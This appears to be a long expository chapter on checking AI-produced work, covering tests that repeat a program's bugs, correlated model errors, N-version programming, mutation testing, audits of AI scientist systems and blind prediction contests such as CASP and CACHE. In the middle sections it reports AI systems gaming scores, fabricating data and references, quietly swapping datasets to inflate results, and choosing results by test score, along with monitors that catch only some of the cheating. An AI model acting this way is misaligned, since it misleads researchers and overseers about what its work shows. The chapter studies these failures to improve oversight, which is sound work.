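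Waiting for a newer model would give less protection if the researcher had not committed to a prompt. Four of the six models released after the registration could still be hacked with at least one of the 11 set-ups, and a researcher free to keep searching could try many more set-ups. Even with a commitment, the next model may misread the technicians' notes as the last one did, particularly if both were trained on the same papers.

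## Getting tests that do not share the answer's errors

Software is a good place to study errors that an answer shares with its test, because one AI model often writes both a program and its tests, and researchers can check both against a program known to be correct. The answer being tested is that the program meets its *specification*, the written description of what it should do.

### A test that agrees with the bug

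Suppose a shop's specification says, "Orders of $50 or more ship free. Smaller orders pay $5." An AI writes this program:

```
def shipping(total):
    if total > 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

The sign ">" means "more than", so a customer who spends exactly $50 pays $5 by mistake. The AI then writes three tests, each of which fails if the two sides of "==" differ:

```
assert shipping(80) == 0
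assert shipping(20) == 5
assert shipping(50) == 5
```

The program passes all three. The last test uses the one amount that the program gets wrong, but the AI has misread "$50 or more" again and written down the wrong charge as the expected result. Software researchers say such a test *triggers* the fault, because it makes the program give a wrong result, but doesn't *detect* it, because detection also requires the right expected result.

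### Tests written after the code

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much it matters whether a model writes its tests before or after its code. They collected faulty programs that five models had written for Python exercises, and left out the faults that were easiest to find. The model then wrote tests either in the same conversation as the faulty program or in a new conversation where it saw only the specification. The tests written after the code found about 14% of the faults, and those written from the specification alone found about 25%.

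Models made little use of the specification when they could also see the code. Adding the specification to the code raised fault detection by only 1.9 percentage points, while then removing the code, leaving only the specification, raised it by another 13. Asking the models to reason step by step or to check their own tests didn't bring detection up to the level they reached with the specification alone. With one of these prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote nearly twice as many tests as it did from the specification alone but found fewer faults.

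Tests from both workflows missed most of the faults. If a missed fault counts as a pass, the likelihood ratio of a pass is at most 1/0.86, or 1.2, for tests written after the code and 1/0.75, or 1.3, for tests written from the specification. *Coverage*, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, was above 95% for nearly every model and workflow, so it did not reveal the problem. The three shipping tests have 100% coverage.

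These percentages apply to hard faults and fairly small models, so they may be too pessimistic for current systems. But a more capable model may be better at copying a mistake. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) tested 11 models from 2025 on real bugs from Java projects, along with the corrected versions. They counted *misguided tests*, which pass on the buggy code and fail on the corrected code. The third shipping test would do the same.

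| Code the model saw | Misguided tests | Tests that caught the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Corrected | 0.46% | 8.51% |

One of the bugs made a text-comparison method treat "abc" as different from "abc" when the two were stored in different formats. A model given this code wrote a test requiring that wrong result. Models that wrote a higher share of bug-catching tests when given corrected code also tended to write a higher share of misguided tests when given buggy code (correlation 0.72).

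Programmers often have no good specification, so Zhao and colleagues had the model look for mistakes in the code and describe what the code was probably meant to do. They then hid the code and had the model write tests from this description. The share of the 318 methods with at least one bug-catching test rose from 14% to 27%. When the model saw a simpler description next to the code, the share rose only to 16%. Hiding the code doesn't always remove the error, because the description can repeat it. One of the researchers and an outside annotator checked descriptions from two models and found the original bug in 15% of one model's descriptions and 21% of the other's.

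Wrong expected results seem to be a bigger problem than badly chosen inputs. In *Coding Triangle*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) had models solve programming-contest problems and write their own tests. The models' programs passed these tests up to 40 percentage points more often than the official ones. When the models chose only the inputs and a correct program supplied the expected results, the gap was at most 5 points.

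*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in AI-written tests, using 6,066 hard faults from AI-written programs. The tests triggered about a third of the faults but detected only 1% to 2%. The researchers then gave the models the specification and the inputs that triggered a fault, hid the code, and asked for new expected results. Detection improved in most cases, at best from 1% to 29%.

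A group that can check only a few things by hand should therefore check expected results. For the shop, someone who hasn't seen the program could read the specification and write down what a $50 order should cost.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose a false answer has a 10% chance of passing each of two tests. If the tests are independent, it passes both 1% of the time. But suppose 8% of false answers come from a misreading that also affects both tests, so that these answers always pass. For each test to pass 10% of false answers overall, it must pass the remaining 92% at a rate *q*, where

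0.08 + 0.92*q* = 0.10

This gives a *q* of about 0.022. If the tests are independent for those other answers, the chance that a false answer passes both is

0.08 + 0.92*q*² ≈ 0.0804

That is about 8%, eight times the figure for independent tests. The table shows what this does to someone who gives the answer a 30% chance beforehand, if true answers always pass:

| Tests passed | False answers that pass | Belief afterwards |
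|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 81% |
| Two independent tests | 1% | 98% |
| Two tests with the shared misreading | 8% | 84% |
| Ten tests with the shared misreading | 8% | 84% |
| One of these tests and an independent one that passes 30% of false answers | 3% | 93% |

The last row shows that a fairly weak test can be more useful than nine good ones if it doesn't share their error. An AI can write hundreds of tests for a program in minutes, but the number of tests is a poor guide to how many misreadings they would catch. The same arithmetic applies to a safety assessment that combines several evaluations that share a blind spot.

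### Separately written programs

An obvious remedy is to get the tests from a different model. Engineers have tried something similar with people in *N-version programming*, where several programmers write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority result is used. Reliability estimates for this method usually assume that the versions fail independently.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more failed together on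 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent.

Students at both universities made each of the shared mistakes that Knight and Leveson first examined. For example, some students checked whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring an angle between them. If the points are on a line, the angle can be either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. Knight and Leveson said the specification wasn't to blame, and thought that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it.

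*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. Of 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently.

The most common mistake was in checking one condition, whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points, which can be far larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in programs from different agents and in all three programming languages.

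Majority voting still helped. Single programs failed 387 times on average, while groups of three failed 131 times. 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. The averages somewhat overstate the benefit of voting, because one very bad program accounts for more than half of the 387, and any two good programs can outvote it. But if two of the three programs share the circle mistake, they outvote the correct one, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

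### When different models make the same error

Studies of question answering also find shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' mistakes are more alike when the models come from the same developer, use the same base architecture, or are individually accurate. A group that picks the two most accurate models to check each other may therefore get less independence than it expects.

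In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, while the best single model was right on 91%. On 98% of questions, at least one model was right, but voting couldn't be used to tell which one.

Some of this agreement may come from wrong options that would tempt almost anyone. To allow for that, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) takes each pair of models, uses all the other models to estimate how often two wrong answers to a given question would match, and checks whether the pair's wrong answers match more often than that. A group choosing a second model could make the same comparison.

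Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o with a Claude and a Gemini model on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. If *n* forecasters have equally large errors with correlation *r*, averaging them is as good as averaging this many independent forecasters:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

That comes to about 1.2 for three models with a correlation of 0.77, and 2.1 for three people with a correlation of 0.2. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions, so the comparison is rough.

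A second model can still be useful. Zhang and colleagues found that combining test inputs from different models exposed more wrong programs than one model's inputs did. A correct program supplied the expected results in that experiment, so the finding doesn't show that a second model would get the $50 charge right.

Using agreement to decide which tests to keep is riskier. Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Meets Verification*, had a model write many programs and many tests separately from the same specification. Their method groups together programs that pass the same tests and gives each group a score:

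score = tests passed × √(programs in the group)

It then uses a program from the top group as the reference and discards every test that this program fails. This raised the share of valid tests by up to 39%, a real gain when many of the invalid tests come from random errors.

The method can do harm when most programs share a misreading. For example, six of ten shipping programs might wrongly charge $5 on a $50 order, and only one of ten correct tests might check that order. The six faulty programs pass nine tests and score 9 × √6, or 22. The four correct programs pass all ten and score 10 × √4, or 20. The method would choose a faulty program and discard the only test that could expose it.

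### Mutation testing

Programmers can measure how severe a set of tests is by putting faults into a program on purpose. In *mutation testing*, a tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. Each copy is called a *mutant* and serves the same purpose as a planted false answer. The tests *kill* a mutant if at least one test gives a different outcome than it did on the original program. The *mutation score* is the share of mutants killed, leaving out mutants that behave the same as the original.

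A tool might make five mutants of the shipping program:

| Change | Do the three tests kill it? |
|---|---|
| ">" becomes "<" | Yes |
| ">" becomes ">=" | Yes |
| 50 becomes 51 | No |
| "return 0" becomes "return 1" | Yes |
| "return 5" becomes "return 6" | Yes |

The score is 4 out of 5, or 80%. The surviving mutant differs from the original on an order of $51, which none of the tests cover. If the AI adds a test that a $51 order ships free, the score rises to 100%. Mutation testing is supposed to help by exposing cases like this that the tests leave out.

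But the faulty program still passes the tests, and the mutant with ">=" is the correct one. Killing that mutant raised the tests' score, even though it meant rejecting the right answer. Mutation testing treats the existing program as correct, so if that program is wrong, a high score may only mean that the tests require its mistakes.

Starting from a program known to be correct would avoid this problem, though the inserted faults may still differ from those an AI makes. Earlier research found that small inserted changes were a reasonable stand-in for human programmers' mistakes, but Hamidi and colleagues think this is less true of AI-written code. Tests chosen for their mutation score triggered 32% of the AI's hard faults, about the same as tests chosen to run as many lines as possible (33%). Both kinds of test detected almost none of these faults.

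Changing a single symbol won't usually reproduce the kind of mistake an AI makes when it misunderstands the specification, as the agents that calculated the wrong circle did. A group can get more realistic faults by saving AI-written programs that people later found to be wrong. It can then have the test writer produce tests for the same tasks without seeing the faulty programs, and count how many of the programs the tests catch. The collection should include mistakes by the model whose work the tests will check, since those are the errors the test writer must not share.

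## Auditing AI systems that run a whole study

An AI scientist system chooses the hypothesis, the experiments, the analysis and the results to report, then delivers a finished paper. The paper may omit much of what a reader needs to judge it, so it can be harder to check than an AI-written program, which a reader can run.

### Where a system can favour its own hypothesis

The AI Scientist, built by the company Sakana AI with university researchers, works on machine learning, where a computer can run every experiment. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, describe its four stages:

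1. Ideas. The system proposes hypotheses, writes a plan for testing each one, and discards any that are too close to published work.
2. Experiments. It writes code and tries many variants over several rounds, from a first attempt through tuning to the main experiments. The best-performing version in each round becomes the starting point for the next.
3. Writing. It writes a paper from its own notes and plots.
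4. Review. A component called the Automated Reviewer scores the paper.

The system's hypothesis can gain an unfair advantage at every stage of the study. The plan may include only tests that the hypothesis is likely to pass. During the experiments, the system may tune its new method for several rounds and barely tune the existing one. When it then selects the version with the best score, that score may be partly due to luck. The notes may omit failed runs, and a reviewer who sees only the paper can't recover them.

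Several newer systems also run whole studies. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2026) presents one that starts from an existing paper and explores from there. *FARS* (2026) describes a system that produced 166 papers in a single deployment. General-purpose coding agents can do this too. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) introduces ResearchArena, which gives such agents only short guidelines for developing ideas, running experiments and writing papers, then has the papers reviewed in three ways.

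### How well automated review agrees with outside review

Lu and colleagues compared the Automated Reviewer's decisions with those of a leading machine learning conference in 2025, and concluded that it performed about as well as human reviewers. The figures for people come from an earlier experiment at another conference, which measured how often reviewers agreed with each other:

| | Human reviewers | Automated Reviewer |
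|---|---|---|
| Accepts a paper that the reference decision accepted | 48% | 83% |
| Accepts a paper that the reference decision rejected | 17% | 52% |
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 66% |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of good papers accepted and the share of bad papers rejected, so it hides a large difference between the Automated Reviewer and human reviewers. The Automated Reviewer accepts 83% of good papers and 52% of bad ones, while a human reviewer accepts 48% and 17%. An acceptance from the Automated Reviewer is therefore weaker evidence that a paper is good, with a likelihood ratio of 1.6 compared with 2.8 for a human reviewer. The comparison used ordinary conference submissions, so it doesn't measure how well the Automated Reviewer judges papers by The AI Scientist.

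The researchers also submitted three of the system's papers to a conference workshop, after picking the most promising outputs by hand at each stage. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers they were handling came from an AI, but not which. One of the three scored above the acceptance threshold. This was a weak test because the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and at that rate at least one of three ordinary papers would be accepted 97% of the time. The researchers themselves judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

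Automated reviewers seem most generous when they see only the paper. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports that in ResearchArena, an automated reviewer that saw only the papers rated the best agent's work as highly as the average human submission to a major conference. AI reviewers who could also inspect the agent's files, and people who checked the reviews, found this rating too high. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, cite an experiment in which agents wrote papers about research they had never done, and AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of them. Some reviewers raised concerns about a paper's integrity and still gave it a passing score.

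Automated reviewers tend to mark papers down for critical statements or warnings about risks, according to research surveyed in *Autonomous Research Agents*. A system that revises its papers until such a reviewer approves could therefore learn to delete its caveats.

### A controlled audit of two systems

In 2025, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah looked for four faults in two open-source systems, The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory. They invented a task so that they could control the data. Each item was a string of coloured shapes with a label that followed a fixed rule, and the system had to develop a program that learned to predict the labels. In most of the experiments, the system had 20,000 items for training, 5,000 for *validation* (choosing between versions of the program) and 10,000 for the final test.

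The first fault was choosing an easy *benchmark*, a standard set of problems for comparing methods. The researchers offered 20 benchmarks at five levels of difficulty, along with the best earlier score on each. When The AI Scientist v2 named a benchmark in its plan, it chose one from the easiest level 47% of the time. When the researchers removed the earlier scores from the prompt, that fell to 18%, close to the 20% expected if choices were spread evenly. The system apparently favored benchmarks with high scores. But every method scores higher on an easy benchmark, so this isn't evidence that the system looked for benchmarks that suited its own method. Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy benchmarks, but it chose one of the first four on the list 82% of the time, regardless of how the list was ordered.

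To catch a system training on the test data, Luo and colleagues gave wrong labels to 20% or 30% of the test items. A program that had never seen those labels could expect to score at most about 80% or 70%. They found no such training in 40 runs. But The AI Scientist v2 reported scores above the limit in five of its 20 runs, and four of those scores were between 97% and 100%. It had replaced the data it was given with a smaller sample or with data it had generated, and its papers did not always mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs and disclosed neither. The researchers had not been looking for replaced data, but they could catch it because they knew that a score of 100% had to be wrong.

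The third experiment gave each system two equally reasonable measures of accuracy and arranged the wrong labels so that one measure came out lower. Neither system consistently reported the higher one. Agent Laboratory's choice depended mainly on which measure the prompt listed first. The AI Scientist v2 reported both measures in 22 of 40 runs and neither in 16, often substituting a measure of its own.

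The clearest fault was choosing what to report by its test score. The researchers took sets of five candidate studies in which the same candidate was best in training, validation and testing, and asked each system to select one. Then they reversed the test scores, so that the best candidate in training and validation had the worst test score, and asked again:

| System | Candidate selected | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
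|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory | Worst in training and validation | 1% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Best in training and validation | 82% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Worst in training and validation | 0% | 49% |

A careful researcher might also hesitate over a candidate that did well in validation but badly in the test, since the gap suggests that something has gone wrong. But a system that selects a candidate by its test score and then reports that score will overstate its result, because the highest of several scores is usually partly due to luck. The simplest remedy is to hide the test scores until the system has chosen.

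### What the logs add

Luo and colleagues then asked whether an auditor could detect these faults. For each fault they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. When a fault was rare or absent in the systems' real output, they inserted it by hand and changed the logs to match. The auditor was a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which saw either the paper alone or the paper with its code and logs:

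| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 51% | 74% |
| Faulty projects flagged | 47% | 78% |
| Sound projects flagged | 44% | 30% |

Random guessing would give 50% correct verdicts. When the auditor sees only the paper, a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06, the same as a pass on the killing test in the enzyme example. Access to the logs and code raises the ratio to 2.6. This access helped most in detecting the use of test data in training, where correct verdicts rose from 46% to 80%, because that fault is visible in the code.

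An auditor with a likelihood ratio of 2.6 still needs someone to check its work. If one project in ten has a particular fault, only about 22% of the projects the auditor flags for that fault will have it. According to Liu and colleagues, the version of the study published in 2026 gives somewhat higher figures of 53.7% correct from the paper alone and 81.5% with the other files.

### Newer audits

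Luo and colleagues tested two systems from 2025, and developers have since replaced the models behind them. More recent audits have found different faults, fewer of which are crude fabrications.

*Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers by nine research agents. Most of the unsupported numbers were real values attached to the wrong experiment, measure or run. Suppose an agent's method scores 84% on one dataset and 71% on another, and the paper gives 84% for both. A checker that only looks for "84%" in the agent's files will approve the false claim, so the auditor has to trace each number to the result it is supposed to describe. The study's tracing program was usually right when it certified a number, but most of the numbers it failed to certify were traceable too. A failed check is therefore a reason to investigate further, not proof of an error.

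*ScientistOne* (2026) reports an audit of 75 papers that found failures in papers from every existing system tested. Up to 21% of references were invented, and some papers described methods that the system hadn't used. The study's own system did better, but its developers also designed the audit, and they had built the system to keep the kind of evidence that the audit checks. An outside audit would be more convincing.

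Systems may behave worse when they can't finish a task honestly. In *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), Liu and colleagues put seven models in situations where the only right answer was to admit failure. They report failed or flawed output in 34.2% of 231 runs. When the data for a study were missing, all seven models made some up, though some of them said so. Removing the pressure to finish greatly reduced undisclosed fabrication, but the models still fabricated data. The situations were deliberately difficult, so the 34.2% is not an estimate of how often ordinary AI-written papers are flawed.

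An auditor can also overlook evidence that is in the logs. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) inserted errors into records of AI research and asked AI auditors to find them. In one case, a coding agent's report had dropped a warning that it had used the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed the omission. The evidence for it was scattered across the records of separate experiments.

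### Anthropic's April 2026 study

Anthropic has run two studies in which AI agents carried out safety research, and the second had many more safeguards than the first. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents a problem with a numerical score. A weak AI model labels some examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model has to learn from those labels without picking up all the mistakes. The problem resembles that of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is

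performance gap recovered = (score reached − weak model's score) / (score with correct labels − weak model's score)

If the weak model scores 60% and the strong model would score 80% after training on correct labels, a method that reaches 75% has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days (800 hours in total), which cost about $18,000. Their best method recovered 0.97.

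The agents could request a score on the test data as often as they liked. As Wen and colleagues acknowledge, this meant that the test data guided the search, and the best of many scores is likely to be too high. Agents also gamed the score in several ways the researchers had not predicted. Capping the number of requests helped only when the cap was extremely low, around ten in hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, says that the researchers detected and disqualified the gamed entries.

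Results on other datasets are better evidence that the methods work. The researchers took two methods that the agents had developed on chat data and applied them to mathematics and coding, adjusting only the settings. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, about twice the human result. The other recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the coding model worse.

Wen and colleagues also tried one method on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, which could easily be chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report it had recovered 0.78 of the gap, so the trial didn't test the method that recovered 0.97. The researchers also suspect that their simple way of applying the method limited the gain, so the result is weak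 evidence either way.

### The August 2026 study

For *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, in small language models. People chose three to five benchmarks for each behaviour and read samples from every one before accepting it. The score combined the benchmarks using a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving only on the easiest ones.

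Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper describing the method, its data and the reasons for expecting it to work. The system froze this paper before anyone saw results. One AI monitor checked the code against the rules and another checked that the paper described the code accurately. A separate program then tested the trained model. For each behaviour, it also ran a further benchmark that the agents never saw.

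For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Selected methods also kept their advantage on models up to 4.7 times as large. They usually did better than the untrained model in audits with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents new scenarios and tries to provoke the bad behaviour. The researchers used the hidden benchmark to choose which leading methods went on to these last two tests, so Petri was a cleaner test of those methods than the benchmark was.

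The agents' best methods also outscored the best ideas from 28 experienced human researchers on all seven behaviours the humans attempted. This comparison favoured the agents, because they could learn from about 150 scored attempts while the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results.

One safeguard rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but with 200 test prompts, it could miss a drop of 11 points or more in the instruction-following score. All ten reported methods passed, although this score fell for every one of them, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. If each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, all ten would fall about once in 1,000 times. The ten results together therefore make the damage fairly clear, even though the check was too weak to detect it in any one model.

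After the runs, a monitor searched the full record of each one, including the agent's written reasoning, and flagged 39 of 1,601 (2.4%) for cheating. None of the 39 produced a method that the study reports, though one reached the top three on its leaderboard. The 2.4% includes only the cheating the monitor found. If it caught half of all cases, the true rate would be nearly 5%. Claude Opus 4.8 also made the final decision on each flagged run, so it may have shared the agents' blind spots.

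### Comparing the two designs

| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Target of the search | One score on one dataset | Three to five benchmarks per behaviour, all of which had to improve |
| What agents submitted | Predictions, as often as they liked | A trained model, which a separate program tested |
| Record made before results | None required | A frozen description of each method |
| Checks for cheating | Researchers disqualified gamed entries | Monitors read the code before scoring and the full record afterwards |
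| Test on new data | Two other datasets, for two methods | A hidden benchmark for every behaviour, then audits with new scenarios |

The August results are easier to trust, but comparing them with the April study can't show which safeguard made the difference, or even that cheating became rarer. The April study gives no overall rate of cheating to compare with the 2.4%. The agents also ran on different models and problems, and the researchers changed all the safeguards at once. To measure the effect of one safeguard, they would have to give the same agents the same problem with and without it. They would also need to plant known cheating in the records to find out how much the monitor misses.

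Agents in August still received a score after every attempt, so their best scores on the visible benchmarks are probably too high, as in April. A higher score also didn't always mean a better method. For deception, Chen and colleagues audited four methods from different points on the leaderboard. On Petri's ten-point scale, where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4, and the winner scored 5.7.

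### What an auditor should ask for

An auditor needs the logs and the code as well as the paper. The system shouldn't be able to edit the logs, and in the April study Wen and colleagues kept the important ones outside the agents' workspaces. The missed warning in *DiscoveryAgent* is a reason to also ask for a record that links each claim to the run that supports it. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) proposes that journals and conferences use the code and results to generate the document that reviewers read, so that the author's account no longer determines what they see first.

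Someone should then run the code again. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) recommends giving this job to an agent that has the code and a description of the method but has never seen the reported numbers. Otherwise it could copy the expected result. A successful rerun shows that the code produces the reported numbers, but the code could still compare the new method with a badly tuned baseline.

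The auditor also needs a list of every run, including those that crashed, failed or went unreported. Without it, nobody can tell whether a score was the only one or the best of 150. Reviewers of the *FARS* papers are told to check each paper against its code, logs and raw output, and to look for faults such as suppressed runs and unequal comparisons.

Checking at this level takes time, so journals may want to audit only a sample. Liu and colleagues use a simple model to estimate how large the sample must be. With their invented figures, a paper written mainly to get accepted costs 0.1 to produce and a more exploratory one costs 0.2, while acceptance is worth 1. Careful reviewers accept 45% of the first kind and 65% of the second, and hurried reviewers do the reverse. If all the ordinary reviewers are hurried and a share *a* of papers gets a careful audit, the average gains are

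written for acceptance: 0.55 − 0.20*a*

exploratory: 0.25 + 0.20*a*

The exploratory paper is worth more only when *a* is above 0.75. The figures are illustrative, so the exact threshold means little, but the example shows that occasional spot checks may not change what authors, or the developers of AI scientist systems, find worth producing.

Finally, the auditor should ask for a test on data that was not used in the work. Chen and colleagues showed why in a side experiment, where a team of agents tried to make a model resist malicious instructions hidden in its input. The agents received scores from only one benchmark, and their best method closed 71% of the gap to a perfect score on it. On two related benchmarks that the agents had not used, the same method closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other.

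## Testing predictions against results nobody has seen

An AI system can't fit its answer to a result it has never seen. Keeping the result from the answerer is one kind of *blinding*, which means keeping someone from knowing a thing that could bias their work. A test can also blind the test designer or the analyst, and each kind of blinding protects different choices:

| Who is blind | To what | What this mainly protects | What can still go wrong |
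|---|---|---|---|
| The answerer | The result | The success criterion, which the answerer can't adjust to fit the result | The result may be easy to guess |
| The test designer | The answer | The experiment and the controls | The designer may miss the answer's weak point |
| The analyst | Which data belong to which condition | The choice of results to report | The data may give the conditions away |

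A blind test is severe only if the result is hard to predict without having the right answer. In the enzyme example, the AI could predict the result of the killing test without seeing it, so hiding the result from the AI would not have improved the test.

### How CASP works

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, tests methods of predicting the shape from the sequence of amino acids. It has taken place every two years since 1994, and a round works like this:

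1. Laboratories offer *targets*, which are structures they have just solved or expect to solve soon, and keep them secret. According to *Protein Target Highlights in CASP16*, 56 groups in 15 countries offered 103 structures for the 2024 round.
2. The organisers publish the sequence of each target but not its structure.
3. Teams send in predicted structures, called models. Under the 2024 rules in CASP's *Questions and Answers*, expert groups usually had three weeks and automatic servers had 72 hours. Nobody could submit more than five models of a structure.
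4. The laboratories hand over their structures, and a program scores each model against them.
5. Independent assessors interpret the scores without knowing who made which model. CASP (2026) doesn't let them compete in the category they judge.

The best-known score is the *global distance test*, or GDT. A program lays the model over the experimental structure and measures how far each amino acid is from its true position. *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* gives the formula:

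GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

Here P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of the right place, and P₂, P₄ and P₈ are the percentages within 2, 4 and 8. If 55% are within 1 ångström, 75% within 2, 90% within 4 and all of them within 8, the GDT is 80. A loose end that makes up 5% of the chain can lower the score by at most 5 points, however far out of place it is.

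The assessors may add their own measures after the models arrive. Hiding the teams' names makes it harder for them to choose measures that favour a particular team. In the 2006 round, the organisers hid the names until the assessors had presented their results to each other (Moult, Fidelis and colleagues, 2007, *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction*).

Removing names does not always hide which AI system wrote an answer. In *Freely accessible large language models for parent education in pediatric immune thrombocytopenia*, reviewers scored chatbots' answers with the names removed, but they could still have recognised a chatbot by its style.

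### Why predictors can't choose an easy test

CASP doesn't let teams choose their targets, so a team can't raise its score by picking proteins that closely resemble known ones. Every target needs an experimental structure, so CASP turns away people who only want a protein modelled. In 2024, the organisers decided which targets went to all teams and gave priority to those least like known proteins. Teams also can't safely skip hard targets, because the scoring penalises missed ones, according to Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*. For 2026, CASP told laboratories that a structure was probably too easy to submit if Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold 3 could model it well.

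The limit of five models matters for a similar reason. A team that could submit a thousand would have a good chance of including an accurate one, just as an AI that runs test B ten times has a good chance of getting a pass. Even five models give some of this advantage, so each team also has to name its best one. In 2024, the teams with the best models of protein complexes had a smaller lead when *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* counted only their first choices. Coding agents also have trouble picking their best model. Zheng (2026) reports in *Dream-Folding-Bench* that they choose between their own attempts at a structure barely better than chance.

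### What CASP has found

Progress was slow at first. Moult and colleagues estimated that typical models based on a related known structure roughly doubled in quality between 1994 and 2006, but the change from one round to the next was often modest. In 2020, DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2, and the median GDT of the best models rose above 90, which is about as accurate as many experiments. The structures had been secret, so training on them could not explain AlphaFold 2's result. In the 2022 round, predictions for complexes of several proteins improved by a similar amount.

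The 2024 round brought much less progress. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, think that models of most single proteins can hardly get closer to the experimental structures, because the experiments have errors of their own. Other categories had plenty of room for improvement:

- **Protein complexes.** Even the leading teams predicted only slightly more than half of them to high accuracy. Complexes that include antibodies or similar molecules were especially hard.
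- **RNA.** Almost all models were poor when no related structure was known.
- **Proteins and RNA with several shapes.** There were ten such targets, and teams predicted a previously unknown shape accurately for only one of them.
- **How strongly a drug binds.** The predicted and measured rankings had a correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.42. That means the best predictions put about 71% of pairs of molecules in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing.

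In the blind RNA test, deep learning, the technique behind AlphaFold, did no better than older methods. This contradicted claims that deep learning had solved the problem.

CASP focused its 2026 round on these weak areas and presented the results in Rome at the end of November. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (毛 and 杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, lists several first places for a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin, including one for antibody and other immune complexes. The report gives no accuracy figures, and a team can rank first with poor predictions if the other teams' are worse.

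### CACHE: making the results to order

CASP can use protein structures that laboratories are solving anyway, but the CACHE challenges (Critical Assessment of Computational Hit-finding Experiments) need new experiments. Teams predict which small molecules will bind to a protein, and the organisers then buy the molecules and test them. The results can't leak before the prediction deadline because the tests haven't been run yet.

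The third challenge used a protein that helps the Covid-19 virus resist the body's defences. *CACHE Challenge #3* (Herasymenko, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports that 23 teams chose 1,739 molecules from a commercial catalogue. The organisers tested them all at the same concentration and retested the 302 that gave a signal or an unclear result. They then tested 166 with a different method and confirmed 28, which nine of the teams had chosen. Each of those teams could then choose up to 50 similar molecules for a second round, to check that the first signal was not a fluke. A committee of drug-industry scientists judged the evidence.

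About 1.6% of the predictions held up. Similar published searches often report success rates above 20%, but according to *The Last Mile Problem* those rates are very probably inflated, because researchers almost never publish searches that fail. The comparison is rough, since some proteins are harder targets than others and researchers differ in what they count as a success. But CACHE counts every molecule from every team, including the failures. For example, *Cache*, one team's account of the first challenge, reports one hit in the first round and four possible hits in the second. A different method partly confirmed only one of the hits.

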